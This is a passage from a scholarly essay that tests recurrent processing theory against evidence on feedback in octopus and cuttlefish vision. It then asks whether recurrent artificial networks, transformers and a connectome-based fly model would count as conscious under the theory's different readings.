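| **Central lobes to optic lobe** | Traced | Inferred from the effects of arousal |

The route from the optic lobe to the retina is the best understood. *Screening-pigment migration in the octopus retina includes control by dopaminergic efferents* (Gleadall, Ohtsu and colleagues, 1993) examines how it helps the eye adapt to darkness. Octopus photoreceptors contain grains of dark pigment that move to the tips of the cells in bright light, shielding them, and withdraw to the base in the dark. The researchers also measured a small voltage that arises when light changes the visual pigment molecules. A flash produced almost 4 millivolts in a dark-adapted retina but a barely detectable voltage in a light-adapted one.

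They then cut the optic nerves to the front half of an octopus's right eye. On the fourth day, after a night in darkness, the grains had withdrawn where the nerves were intact but remained at the tips where the nerves were cut. Cutting a nerve stops signals in both directions, so this experiment alone does not show that the retina needs a signal from the brain.

Two further experiments strengthen that conclusion. When the researchers bathed isolated light-adapted retinas in dopamine for 15 minutes, the grains withdrew and the voltage increased. Closely related chemicals did not have this effect. In octopuses treated with reserpine, a drug that depletes dopamine, the grains stayed at the tips even in the dark and with the optic nerves intact.

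This feedback controls gain by moving pigment, which takes tens of minutes. Local recurrence in Lamme's account takes a fraction of a second, so pigment movement cannot be the kind of interaction he describes.

The same fibres may also have faster effects. Suzuki and Tasaki (1983), in *Inhibitory retinal efferents from dopaminergic cells in the optic lobe*, recorded the octopus retina's responses to light while they applied dopamine or repeatedly stimulated the optic nerve. Dopamine markedly increased the electroretinogram, the combined voltage of the retina. The fibres could still be inhibitory, as the paper's title describes them, because the electroretinogram does not measure the spikes that photoreceptors send to the brain.

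Gleadall and colleagues cite evidence that these fibres fire in response to signals from the eye, which closes the loop. They also describe fine side branches through which photoreceptors inhibit one another. Both kinds of inhibition help give light at the centre of a small region the opposite effect to light around it. This simple form of contextual modulation occurs before the signal reaches the brain. It sharpens local contrast but does not group features into objects.

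In *Pre- and postsynaptic excitation and inhibition at octopus optic lobe photoreceptor terminals*, Piscopo, Moccia and colleagues stimulated the optic nerve in slices of optic lobe and recorded the combined voltages of many cells. A drug that blocks certain glutamate receptors stopped transmission from the photoreceptors to the next cells. Acetylcholine, another transmitter, markedly reduced or blocked the responses. Some neurons in the lobe make acetylcholine, so they could control the photoreceptors' output in a living animal. But the researchers added the acetylcholine to the slices themselves, so the result does not identify which neurons would release it.

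Bundles of fibres connect the two optic lobes, and information crosses from one side to the other. In 1961, W. R. A. Muntz found that octopuses that learned a visual task with one eye could perform it with the other. The information may travel directly between the lobes or through the central brain.

Fibres from deeper brain regions end in the plexiform layer, where the photoreceptor axons also end. They are the most interesting candidates for Lamme's theory because they could bring the results of later processing back to the first visual stage in the brain. The available physiology suggests a simpler role, adjusting vision to the animal's state. Songco-Casey and colleagues mention an early study in which arousal changed the octopus brain's electrical responses to visual stimuli. They also found a small group of cells in the outer granular layer that make octopamine, which makes Lawf2 cells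 more excitable in flying flies. The octopamine cells could play this role without carrying information about a particular scene.

### Cell types without a wiring diagram

Songco-Casey and colleagues set out to catalogue the cell types in the octopus's visual system. They used single-cell RNA sequencing, which reveals which genes are active in individual cells, on the optic lobes of two juveniles. After removing cells that were probably not neurons, they had 26,092 cells in 33 clusters. They then used fluorescent probes to locate each kind of cell in the lobe.

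The mature neurons fell into six broad classes, mostly according to whether they use dopamine, glutamate, both, or acetylcholine. The outer granular layer contained at least eight clusters, although Young had distinguished only three broad classes of amacrine cell there. The vertebrate retina has a similar variety of amacrine cells, with different types performing different visual computations.

Most vertebrate amacrine cells use the inhibitory transmitters GABA or glycine, but those of the octopus mainly use dopamine, and the researchers found no significant population of GABA neurons. Dopamine can excite or inhibit a cell depending on its receptors, so identifying the transmitter does not show whether a given connection would amplify or suppress a signal.

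A broad band of cells in the inner granular layer uses both dopamine and glutamate. That layer also contains the neurons that project to the retina, so some cells in the band could be the source of the dopamine in Gleadall's experiments. Researchers would have to trace the cells' axons to find out, which Songco-Casey and colleagues list as future work.

Other gene surveys also identify cells that could take part in a loop without showing which cells connect to which. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* covers very young common octopuses, and *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* includes more than 45,000 optic lobe cells from hatchling and adult squid.

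The most detailed cephalopod wiring data come from the vertical lobe, which stores long-term memories. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (2023) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a small piece of it. The reconstruction mapped 516 cellular processes (the branches and fibres of cells), according to a 2025 follow-up, *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*. About 1.8 million axons bring sensory information to the lobe's roughly 25 million cells. These axons connect to two types of amacrine cell, which form two parallel, interconnected feedforward networks.

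Signals cross this part of the vertical lobe in a feedforward pattern. This provides little evidence about vision, because a loop between the vertical and optic lobes would extend beyond the reconstructed tissue, and the optic lobe has its own circuits.

### Recording from the optic lobe

For decades, researchers could not record how individual neurons in the optic lobe respond to what an octopus sees. The neurons are tiny and tightly packed, so electrodes picked up signals from too many at once. Judit Pungor, Angelique Allen and Cristopher Niell at the University of Oregon solved this problem by injecting a dye that glows when it binds calcium, which enters active neurons. The Transmitter reports that the method was working consistently by 2022.

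The researchers place an isolated octopus eye and brain in a small chamber of cold salt water, with the eye facing a screen. The screen shows flashing squares, moving dots and sweeping bars while a microscope records activity in the optic lobe.

Neighbouring parts of the scene activate neighbouring parts of the optic lobe. Some neurons respond when light increases and others when it decreases, as in flies and vertebrates. Most of the neurons that respond to decreases are in the deeper layers. Among the neurons that respond to increases, those in the deeper layers respond best to smaller stimuli than those nearer the surface do. The lobe therefore transforms the image from layer to layer.

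A purely feedforward system could produce all of these results. If surface neurons inhibit their neighbours' input to deeper neurons, the deeper neurons will respond more strongly to small stimuli than to large ones, even if no signals return to the surface. Calcium signals also change too slowly to separate a neuron's first response from a change a few tens of milliseconds later, a distinction that Lamme's recordings from monkeys depended on.

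The team still wants to find out whether individual neurons prefer particular orientations or directions of motion, as many neurons in flies and mammals do. They also hope to switch off particular cell types once genetic tools are available. Sam Reiter, at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, has begun electrical recordings in living squid and other cephalopods, which could provide the timing information that calcium imaging lacks.

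### How cuttlefish complete broken outlines

Cuttlefish provide better evidence of perceptual organisation than of feedback. A cuttlefish changes its skin pattern to match the seabed, so researchers can learn something about how it has interpreted the scene without training it. In 2012, Sarah Zylinski, Anne-Sophie Darmaillacq and Nadav Shashar placed European cuttlefish on printed backgrounds to test whether they treat a broken outline as a whole object.

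Some backgrounds showed complete circles, and others showed circles with gaps. As controls, the researchers used a plain background and two versions of the broken circles, one with each fragment rotated in place and one with the fragments scattered. The cuttlefish responded similarly to the complete and broken circles, but used a different body pattern when the fragments were rotated or scattered. The researchers concluded that the animals had joined the aligned fragments into circles and treated the others as small separate objects.

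The turned fragments are the most important control because they match the fragments of the broken circle in number, length and approximate position. A cuttlefish that only measured the amount of edge in each region should therefore have responded to both the same way. The Kanizsa test used a similar control, but with trained bees.

In *Visual Equivalence and Amodal Completion in Cuttlefish*, Lin and Chiao (2017) trained pharaoh cuttlefish to distinguish pictures of shrimp from pictures of fish, then covered part of each picture. The animals could still recognise the partly hidden prey, although individuals differed. This is evidence of amodal completion, in which an animal treats a partly hidden object as whole.

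Lin and Chiao themselves suggest that the cuttlefish may instead have recognised a visible feature of the prey's body. The animals' performance depended on whether the front or back half was covered, which would make sense if the most useful features are at the front. A cuttlefish that recognises a shrimp by its head does not need to represent the hidden tail. The same explanation could apply to field experiments in which wild tits avoided a partly hidden dummy predator.

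The review *What can fish brains tell us about visual perception?* attributes both amodal completion and illusory contours to grouping mechanisms that help an animal process objects as wholes. But the two involve different experiences. People see an illusory edge in a Kanizsa triangle. In amodal completion, such as when a dog stands behind a fence, they do not see the parts behind the slats and only treat the visible parts as belonging to one dog. Even a clear case of amodal completion in a cuttlefish would therefore not show that it sees the missing part.

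The experiment with broken circles avoids Lin and Chiao's problem, since no fragment is more recognisable than another, but its result does not require feedback either. Suppose a later neuron adds up the signals of eight edge detectors spaced around a circle, each tuned to the circle's direction at that point, and responds if at least five are active. A complete circle activates all eight, and a circle with gaps at two of the points activates six. If every remaining fragment is turned by 90 degrees, none is active. The later neuron could then influence the skin pattern without sending signals back to earlier neurons.

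A cuttlefish would need many such neurons to handle objects of different sizes in different places, and recurrent connections might do the same job with fewer cells. That makes feedback plausible, but an optic lobe with tens of millions of neurons may not need to save cells. The backgrounds also stayed in view while the animals settled on a pattern, so the response doesn't show the order of processing. In Lamme's scheme, a feedforward sweep can prepare an action unconsciously, and a change of camouflage could be such an action.

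Researchers could use Niell's preparation to test the alternatives. They could show an octopus or cuttlefish eye a complete circle, a broken circle and a broken circle with its fragments turned, while recording from the outer layers and the medulla. If neurons facing a gap in the broken circle responded late, and stopped responding when researchers blocked signals from deeper cells, feedback would be filling in the outline. If only medulla neurons distinguished the broken circle from the turned fragments, the feedforward explanation would be more plausible.

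### The claim that cephalopods lack reentry

Some writing gives the impression that cephalopods lack the feedback needed for consciousness. In *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes*, Jerath, Crawford and Barnes (2015) write that researchers have not observed in cephalopods the kind of reentrant connectivity that links the thalamus and cortex in mammals. Reentry is the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's term for a continuing two-way exchange of signals between brain areas.

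Jerath and colleagues make this claim only in passing, in a theory about the human thalamus, and cite Edelman for it. Its source is probably a 2005 paper in which David Edelman, Bernard Baars and Anil Seth asked whether birds and cephalopods meet necessary conditions for consciousness. They found a strong case for birds and considered the case for cephalopods open. The source is uncertain because Jerath and colleagues credit the claim to a work by Edelman alone and cite a paper by Edelman and co-authors for other points.

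The claim was about what researchers had observed, and when it appeared they had no reliable way to look for reentry in the optic lobe. Backward connections alone would also not have counted as reentry. Gleadall and colleagues cite electron microscope studies from the 1960s that had already found fibres running from the optic lobe to the retina. These fibres form a loop, but it slowly adjusts pigment rather than carrying an exchange between areas that are both analysing a scene. Jerath and colleagues themselves treat it as an open question whether octopuses are conscious through a reentrant mechanism or some other one.

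Later studies have added cell types, maps of visual responses and a partial wiring diagram of a memory centre. None has demonstrated reentry in Edelman's sense or searched the optic lobe in a way that could have ruled it out. Ruling it out would require something like a map of the medulla's axons showing that none return to the outer layers, or an experiment in which silencing the inputs from central lobes left visual responses unchanged.

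### The three readings applied to cephalopods

Cephalopods meet the minimal reading. Photoreceptors drive the optic lobe, whose fibres to the retina fire in response and act on photoreceptors in turn.

The octopus also meets the sensory-feedback reading, since both dopamine from the optic lobe and inhibition between photoreceptors change how the retina responds to light. The stricter version requires feedback to carry content, and whether the octopus meets it depends on how precisely the fibres return to the part of the retina that activated them. If each fibre spreads widely, it can carry little more than the general level of light. Either way, the comparison with the vertebrate retina weakens this evidence as much as it weakened the evidence from the fly.

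For the perceptual-organisation reading, the broken circles are good evidence that cuttlefish organise a scene, but no experiment has tested whether feedback helps them do it. The evidence also comes from different animals. Zylinski and colleagues studied European cuttlefish, Lin and Chiao studied a different species, and the experiments on retinal feedback and the calcium imaging used two species of octopus. Anyone who combines these findings assumes that the optic lobes of octopuses and cuttlefish work in similar ways. This is reasonable because the lobes share layers, but it needs testing.

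Researchers have mapped the connections of a complete optic lobe in the fly and silenced individual types of feedback cell, but the feedback they understand best adjusts signals and does not organise scenes. Cuttlefish show a promising sign of scene organisation, but researchers know hardly anything about the circuit that produces it. A defender of Lamme's theory therefore has somewhat better behavioural grounds for thinking that a cuttlefish represents whole objects than that a fly does, but much weaker grounds for saying that recurrence is responsible.

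The size of the cephalopod optic lobe does not establish that feedback organises a scene there, because more neurons leave room both for such feedback and for long feedforward chains that could produce the same result.

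## Whether the theory also counts recurrent artificial networks as conscious

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that each add up their weighted inputs and turn the sum into an output, like the neurons in the two-stage model above. In a recurrent network, the output of some units returns as input to the same or earlier units. Engineers have built recurrent networks since the 1980s. If feedback is enough for a conscious sensation in a fly, it may be enough in these programs too.

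The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Local recurrence is enough for a conscious sensation.
2. Some artificial networks have local recurrence.
3. Those networks therefore have conscious sensations.

The conclusion follows only if "local recurrence" means the same thing in the first premise, that it is sufficient for consciousness, and the second, that artificial networks have it. On the minimal reading, the second premise is clearly true, but the first is hard to believe because it implies that two connected neurons are conscious. On the sensory-feedback reading, the second premise is true of many networks that process images or sounds, but anyone who thinks a retina isn't conscious has to reject the first. On the perceptual-organisation reading, the first premise is more plausible, but the second requires evidence that a network's loops organise a scene. On the cortical reading,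 the second premise is false of any network that runs on an ordinary computer.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that artificial units can fill the role of neurons. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, supply it by classifying Lamme's theory as a form of computational functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. They infer that, if Lamme is right, a purely feedforward network is unconscious however intelligent it becomes, and an artificial system would need the right kind of top-down feedback to have experiences.

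### Four kinds of network

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence one item at a time, such as the successive sounds in a recording. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997. In the version now in common use, each unit has a memory cell that changes at every step:

```
c(t) = k(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)
h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))
```

Here c is the content of the cell, g is possible new content and h is the unit's output. The gates k, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the cell keeps, takes in and passes on. The gates and g depend on the current input and on the previous outputs of the whole layer, so the layer's output feeds back into it. If k stays at 0.9 and nothing new enters, the cell still holds about 35 per cent of its original content after ten steps.

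An LSTM therefore meets the minimal reading. If its input comes from a microphone, it also meets the sensory-feedback reading, because lateral signals within the layer alter its response to the current sound. The same network could forecast electricity demand with the same loops, but it would then have no sensory pathway in the ordinary sense. Its equations don't require it to group features into objects, although it might learn to.

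Some image-recognition networks come closer to Lamme's account. In 2017, Courtney Spoerer, Patrick McClure and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte added lateral and top-down connections to small networks that recognise digits. The recurrent versions did better than feedforward ones of similar size, including when other shapes partly covered the digits. In 2018, Drew Linsley and colleagues trained a network with lateral connections to decide whether two dots lay on the same dashed curve among distracting curves. A single recurrent layer matched or outperformed much larger feedforward networks.

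To solve the second task, the network has to group dashes into a contour, which is part of perceptual organisation. The evidence that loops do the grouping is better for this network than for any insect, because the researchers designed the circuit and could compare it with versions that lacked the loops. However, tracing one curve requires much less than representing a scene as unified objects.

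Most large language models are transformers, which represent text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer updates the representation of every token using the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network produces a new token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

A standard transformer is feedforward within a step, because signals pass through its layers once for each new token. Its output does return as input, and someone who holds the minimal reading could count this as a loop. But the loop carries little information, since a choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, and the thousands of numbers that the last layer produces are not fed back.

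This loop also cannot do what feedback does in Lamme's monkeys, where a returning signal changes a V1 neuron's response to a line that is still on the screen. In the usual language model, each token draws only on earlier ones, so a new token never changes how the network represents the text before it. The returned output is a new stimulus, as when a person writes down a word and then reads it. A standard transformer therefore does not qualify under the sensory-feedback reading. Chandaria and colleagues call the loop "a very shallow form of iteration", though they add that a feedforward design does not settle how the network is organised functionally.

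Some newer transformers do send activity back through the same layers before they produce a token. Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, repeatedly passes its activity through a block of four layers and supplies the original input again at each pass. Ouro, another looped model from 2025, runs through its whole stack of layers several times. In both, the same units process the input again, and the results of the previous pass alter their response. The developers of the leading commercial models publish too little about their designs to show whether any of those models works this way.

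Looping a transformer's layers is a limited form of recurrence. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), it can expand what the network computes but does not let it track a changing situation indefinitely, because the number of layers and loops still limits how far information can travel. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro and Huginn have something that functions as a global workspace. This is more relevant to Dehaene's theory than to Lamme's, because Lamme associates the wide availability of information with access rather than with seeing.

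| Network | Minimal reading | Sensory-feedback reading | Perceptual-organisation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | Yes | Yes, if its input comes from a sensor | Not by design |
| **Recurrent image recognition** | Yes | Yes | In part, for networks that group contours |
| **Standard transformer** | Only through its own output | No | No |
| **Looped transformer** | Yes | Yes, if text counts as sensory input | No evidence |

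### Two indicators from Lamme's theory

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned several theories of consciousness into a list of 14 indicators for AI systems. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, reproduces the list. Two of the indicators come from Lamme's theory:

- **RPT-1:** the system's input modules rely on algorithmic recurrence
- **RPT-2:** these modules represent what they perceive in an organised and integrated way

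An input module is a part of the system that processes incoming information, such as an image. Recurrence is algorithmic if the system applies the same operation repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. Signals do not have to return physically to the same components.

RPT-1 is close to the sensory-feedback reading, and the recurrent image-recognition networks satisfy it. RPT-2 describes perceptual organisation but does not mention recurrence, so a feedforward network could satisfy it. A system with both indicators would come close to the perceptual-organisation reading but could still fall short, because the list does not require the recurrence to produce the organisation. For example, the system might use recurrence only to remember the previous frame of a film, and organise each frame in a feedforward pass.

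Butlin and colleagues adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. They suggested that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that no obvious technical barrier prevented engineers from building one with all the indicators. Their 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, keeps the two RPT indicators and explains how the presence of an indicator should affect a person's degree of belief that a system is conscious. Finding that a network satisfies RPT-1 should matter a good deal to someone confident of both Lamme's theory and functionalism, but little to someone who doubts either.

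### Scores from the Digital Consciousness Model

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) use 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and more informal views, to estimate how far the evidence should shift the probability that a system is conscious.

Two of the stances are versions of Lamme's theory. "Recurrent processing (pure)" attributes consciousness to any system that runs recursive loops over incoming or internally generated data, however simple the system, as long as the feedback is structured enough for the system to re-evaluate or transform information in light of itself. This stance is slightly stricter than the minimal reading. "Recurrent processing (perceptual)" requires loops that refine perceptual representations. It also treats integration and similarity to biological systems as evidence, so it resembles the perceptual-organisation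 reading.

The model starts by giving every system a one in six probability of being conscious. Experts then estimate the probability that the system has each of 206 specific properties, and the model uses their estimates to infer broader features such as recurrence. On the pure stance, recurrence belongs to the strongest category of evidence. If a system definitely has it, the odds of consciousness are multiplied by about 45, and if the system definitely lacks it, they are multiplied by about 0.1. The starting odds are 1 to 5, so recurrence alone would raise the probability of consciousness to about 0.9, and its absence alone would lower the probability to about 0.02.

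Shiller and colleagues scored four systems, including ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed fixed scripts. The table gives the typical (median) results.

| System | Pure recurrent stance | All 13 stances, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| **Chickens** | Below humans, above the language models | 0.47 |
| **Language models of 2024** | Above the starting value of 0.17 | 0.08 |
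| **ELIZA** | 0.03 | 0.006 |

The pure stance was one of only four on which the evidence favoured consciousness in the language models. On the perceptual stance, the evidence counted against it. But the favourable result is fragile, because when the researchers started from a probability of 0.5, the evidence on the pure stance raised it if they held that starting value loosely and lowered it if they held it more firmly.

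It is also unclear whether the result reflects feedback. One survey question was whether the system applies "the same (or similar) functions multiple times" to its input. An expert could answer yes for a standard transformer because its layers resemble one another or because it takes its own output as input, but neither would be local recurrence in Lamme's sense.

Humans got their lowest score on the pure stance, although human brains have many feedback connections. Shiller and colleagues say low human scores mainly reflect a shortage of good indicators for a stance. If so, the same shortage limits what the pure stance can show about chickens and language models. They also warn against treating any of the probabilities as real estimates, because these depend heavily on the starting value. They place more trust in the ranking of the systems.

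Thirteen consciousness experts gave the pure stance an average plausibility rating of 3.2 out of 10 and the perceptual stance 3.9. They rated only integrated information theory and a theory about electromagnetic fields lower than the pure stance. Shiller and colleagues leave scoring insects for future work, so we don't yet know whether their model would score a fly higher than a language model.

### The unfolding argument

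An engineer can replace any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps with a feedforward one that produces the same output. Suppose a network has three areas, A, B and C, with one linear neuron in each. A receives a stimulus of 1 at every step. A excites B, and B excites C and sends feedback to A. All three connections have a weight of 0.5.

| Time step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
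| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **3** | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At step 3, feedback from B raises A's activity from 1 to 1.25. To unfold the network, the engineer builds a separate copy of each area for each step, which makes nine areas. The feedback from B at step 2 to A at step 3 now goes forward from the second copy of B to the third copy of A, with the same weight of 0.5, so the third copy of A also has an activity of 1.25. Every connection runs from an earlier copy to a later one, and no signal returns to an area it has left.

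*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* unrolls a network of three neurons in the same way, a standard technique in machine learning. The unrolled network grows with time, because each further step adds three more neurons. If each step lasted one millisecond, unrolling one second of activity in a fly's optic lobe, which has nearly 50,000 neurons, would take almost 50 million neurons.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog used this equivalence to object to theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. Their main targets were Lamme's theory and integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts. They argue that a science of consciousness ultimately relies on what subjects report or do. A recurrent system and its unfolded version respond identically to every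 input, so no experiment based on reports or behavior can show that only one of them is conscious. Researchers also cannot use the loops themselves as evidence, because they are trying to establish that the loops matter.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. If a defender accepts that the unfolded system is conscious, recurrence is not necessary and the theory is false. If the defender denies it, no experiment can test the denial.

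Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the objection assumes a functionalist or behaviourist view of consciousness, and that scientists can study causal structure without first accepting that view. Lamme could reply similarly, since he has long argued that neural evidence should count as much as reports. In people, recurrence changes along with many other signs of conscious vision, and a theory that explains the whole pattern could have enough support for scientists to trust it over a report in an unusual case. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that appeals to first-person experience cannot rescue these theories.

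The reply makes it reasonable to believe that recurrence matters in human brains, where nobody can unfold the circuits and where disturbing feedback changes what people report. It helps less with artificial networks, because all the evidence comes from brains in which the loop and the computation it performs occur together. That evidence cannot show which of the two an artificial network would need to be conscious.

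The unfolding argument also has an odd result for RPT-1. The nine-area network contains no loop, but its three sets of areas have identical weights, so it applies the same operation three times and still has algorithmic recurrence by the definition above. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* makes the corresponding point about transformers. A feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers, and a recurrent network is the special case in which all the layers share weights.

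Someone who accepts RPT-1 as the right measure can therefore avoid the dilemma by saying that both the recurrent network and its exact unfolded copy are conscious. But if an engineer adjusts the copy's weights so that the three sets differ slightly, its output will hardly change, though it no longer repeats exactly the same operation. The defender would have to say how much the operations can differ before the copy stops being conscious, and reports would not help answer this either.

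### Extra layers in place of loops

A comparison between people and artificial networks suggests that depth can replace recurrence in practice. Noor Seijdel, Jessica Loke and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to recognise objects on backgrounds that ranged from plain to cluttered, and followed some of the pictures with a mask. Masking reduced accuracy more when the background was complex. This fits Lamme's view that the visual system needs recurrent processing to separate a figure from its surroundings.

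The researchers also tested artificial networks, including residual networks (ResNets), which are feedforward image-recognition networks in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layers' output. If all the layers of a ResNet shared the same weights, it would be an unfolded recurrent network. Complex backgrounds impaired shallow feedforward networks more than deeper feedforward networks or recurrent ones.

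A shallow ResNet thus behaved somewhat like a person when a visual mask interrupts their recurrent processing, and a deep one behaved more like a person shown no mask. Good performance on cluttered scenes therefore does not prove recurrence. A fly's ability to find a figure against a complicated background would not prove it either. The experiment did not show that a deep ResNet represents the object as a unified figure, because a network can recognise a bicycle in a cluttered street from scattered clues.

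### Could a feedforward system count?

Lamme's functionalism leaves room for this possibility. In the 2025 comparison table, he describes the relevant functions as "mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains", which suggests that recurrence is one way to carry out a function and that another system might do it differently. But he also says that experience from purely feedforward processing would seriously challenge his theory. Whether both statements can be true depends on what the function is.

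Few functionalists define mental states only by the outputs they produce. If they did, an unfolded network would qualify automatically. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the problem with such a definition using Hilary Putnam's example of people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Their internal states still register an injury and cause a desire for relief.

A second possibility is that the function is perceptual organisation, in which case a feedforward network that organised a scene would be conscious. Existing programs such as Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, already do part of this. Segment Anything outlines individual objects in photographs, and a feedforward transformer performs most of the computation. It is uncertain whether its internal representation is as unified as Lamme requires, but the absence of loops would no longer disqualify it.

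This interpretation would make the case for insects easier in one respect, because an experiment that found figure-ground separation in a fly would not also have to show that feedback was responsible. But the theory would lose its most distinctive claim, that a feedforward sweep is always unconscious. It would become a theory of perceptual organisation, which primates happen to achieve through recurrence.

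On the third interpretation, the looping process is part of the function. Chandaria and colleagues come close to this view when they count the "causal topology" of information processing (which steps influence which others) among the computational functions that matter. The recurrent network and its unfolded copy then perform different functions, even though they produce the same outputs. Lamme could keep his claim about feedforward processing, but he would need to explain why the loop matters once the organisation is in place.

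Lamme might argue that unified experience requires the parts of a percept to influence one another, so that the whole face affects the response to the eye while the eye affects the response to the face. In an unfolded network, a later copy can receive information about the whole, but it never influences the earlier copy from which that information came. According to the unfolding argument, no report could reveal whether this difference affects experience. Lamme's other reasons, that we see whole objects and that illusions persist when we know better, would also apply to a feedforward system that organised a scene. His arguments therefore support the second interpretation, while his prediction about feedforward processing requires the third.

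### A working model of fly vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen, Fabian Tschopp and colleagues describe an artificial network that models the motion pathways in the fruit fly's optic lobe. It represents 64 cell types, including L1, Mi1, T4 and T5, and the feedback cells C2, C3 and Lawf2. The connections between its neurons follow the fly's connectome, so its loops are copies of the fly's.

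Each model neuron has a voltage V, which changes according to this equation:

```
τ · dV/dt = −V + V_rest + stimulus + Σ w·f(V_other)
```

The constant τ determines how fast the neuron reacts, and V_rest is its voltage without input. Only the photoreceptors receive the stimulus directly. The last term adds up signals from the other neurons. The function f replaces a negative voltage with zero, and each weight w depends partly on the number of synapses in the connectome.

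A wiring diagram does not contain the time constants, resting voltages or strengths of individual synapses. The researchers gave all neurons of a type the same values, which left only 734 unknown numbers for a network of more than 45,000 neurons. They then used machine learning to find values that let the network estimate motion in film clips. The network's activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies, although it was not trained on recordings from flies. For example, its T4 neurons responded to moving bright edges and its T5 neurons to moving dark ones, as they do in flies.

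The model meets the minimal reading if artificial neurons count. It also meets the sensory-feedback reading, because signals from C2 and other cells alter the network's response to the current image. On these readings, a theorist who considers the fly conscious because of the loops in its optic lobe must also consider the model conscious or name a relevant difference.

The perceptual-organisation reading supports a more cautious conclusion. The researchers trained the network to estimate motion, which doesn't require separating a figure from its background or completing a contour. As in the fly, nobody has shown that the feedback organises a scene. The question is easier to investigate in the model, because a researcher can remove C2's output to one part of the network and leave the rest intact, which the experiments on living flies could not do.

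### Ways to distinguish the fly from the model

One answer is to accept that both are conscious. This is consistent, but it implies that a user could create a new subject of experience by starting the program on a laptop, and perhaps end that subject's existence by pausing the program. If the reading of the theory that leads to this answer also counts the retina and the spinal cord as conscious, the model is another reason to doubt that reading.

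A defender of the theory could also point out that the model lacks a central brain, a body and octopamine, and covers less than a tenth of the cell types in the male optic lobe. But Lamme's theory says that local recurrence is enough, so a defender who requires a central brain or a body has changed the theory. The gap may also shrink. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simplified simulation of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, and McClelland mentions work towards emulating the brain of a fruit fly larva. If missing parts are the only difference, each improvement makes it harder to count the fly as conscious but not the program.

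A third answer rests on the difference between simulated and physical causation. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In a living fly, activity in L1 physically drives C2, and C2 releases a transmitter that inhibits L1. In a simulation on an ordinary computer, each neuron's voltage is a number in memory that the processor reads and updates. No signal travels between one component that acts as L1 and another that acts as C2, so on this view the program only describes a loop.

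Whether Searle's comparison applies depends on what kind of thing experience is. If conscious vision consists in organising information, it resembles addition, which a simulated calculator does perform, and the simulation could have it. Computational functionalists hold this view. If conscious vision instead depends on physical interaction among the parts, it resembles rain, and simulated rain is not wet. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the claim that a computer could have mental states depends on three assumptions: that a computer could in principle calculate what the brain does, that it could do so in practice, and that the calculation would preserve the organisation on which mental states depend. Lappalainen's model supports the first two for part of the fly's visual system, but the dispute about simulation concerns the third.

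Someone who adopts the physical answer also has to specify which physical loops count. Many computer memory cells store one bit using two circuits that drive each other. These physical loops exist whether the computer is running a recurrent network, a feedforward one or a spreadsheet. If any physical loop were enough, the small network argument would apply to every such cell.

A computer running the three-area network for three steps can perform the same multiplications and additions as one running its unfolded, nine-area copy. Under a theory concerned with the physical causes inside the computer, there might then be no important difference between the two networks.

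Requiring physical causation would not exclude all artificial systems. An engineer could build a chip with a separate electronic circuit for each neuron in Lappalainen's model and a wire for each connection. The circuit for C2 would then physically inhibit the circuit for L1. A theorist who counts the fly as conscious but not the program or the chip needs a condition about living tissue or particular kinds of cell.

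A more modest position is that the evidence supports a judgement about the fly but not about the model. McClelland argues that what we know about consciousness comes from organisms, mainly humans. He thinks we can cautiously extend this knowledge to other animals, but that with AI we hit an "epistemic wall", because we cannot tell from it whether a process is sufficient for experience by itself or only inside an organism. He recommends agnosticism about hypothetical AI systems that have every proposed indicator of consciousness, and thinks doubts about current AI are well founded.

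This would let a defender treat the fly and the model differently without claiming to know that the model is unconscious. But Lamme's experiments also leave open whether recurrence is sufficient in an animal without a cortex. Like us, a fly has a nervous system made of living neurons, and the model does not, but we do not know whether that is the part of the human background that matters. Anyone who invokes McClelland's wall to withhold judgment about computers because of their untested differences from humans should also be much less confident about the fly.

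## Versions of the theory that require cerebral cortex

Some theorists would count neither a fly nor a simulation of its optic lobe as conscious. They can restrict recurrent processing theory to the cerebral cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Insects, octopuses and computers have no cortex. The restriction also excludes the retina and the spinal cord, which are hard to exclude under the sensory-feedback reading.

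The cortical requirement needs a better justification than that its result is convenient. A rule that the loop must run inside a skull would exclude most of the same systems, but nobody would accept it. Defenders of the requirement have to show that the cortex, or something in it, contributes to experience in a way that loops elsewhere do not.

### Feedback to the primary visual cortex

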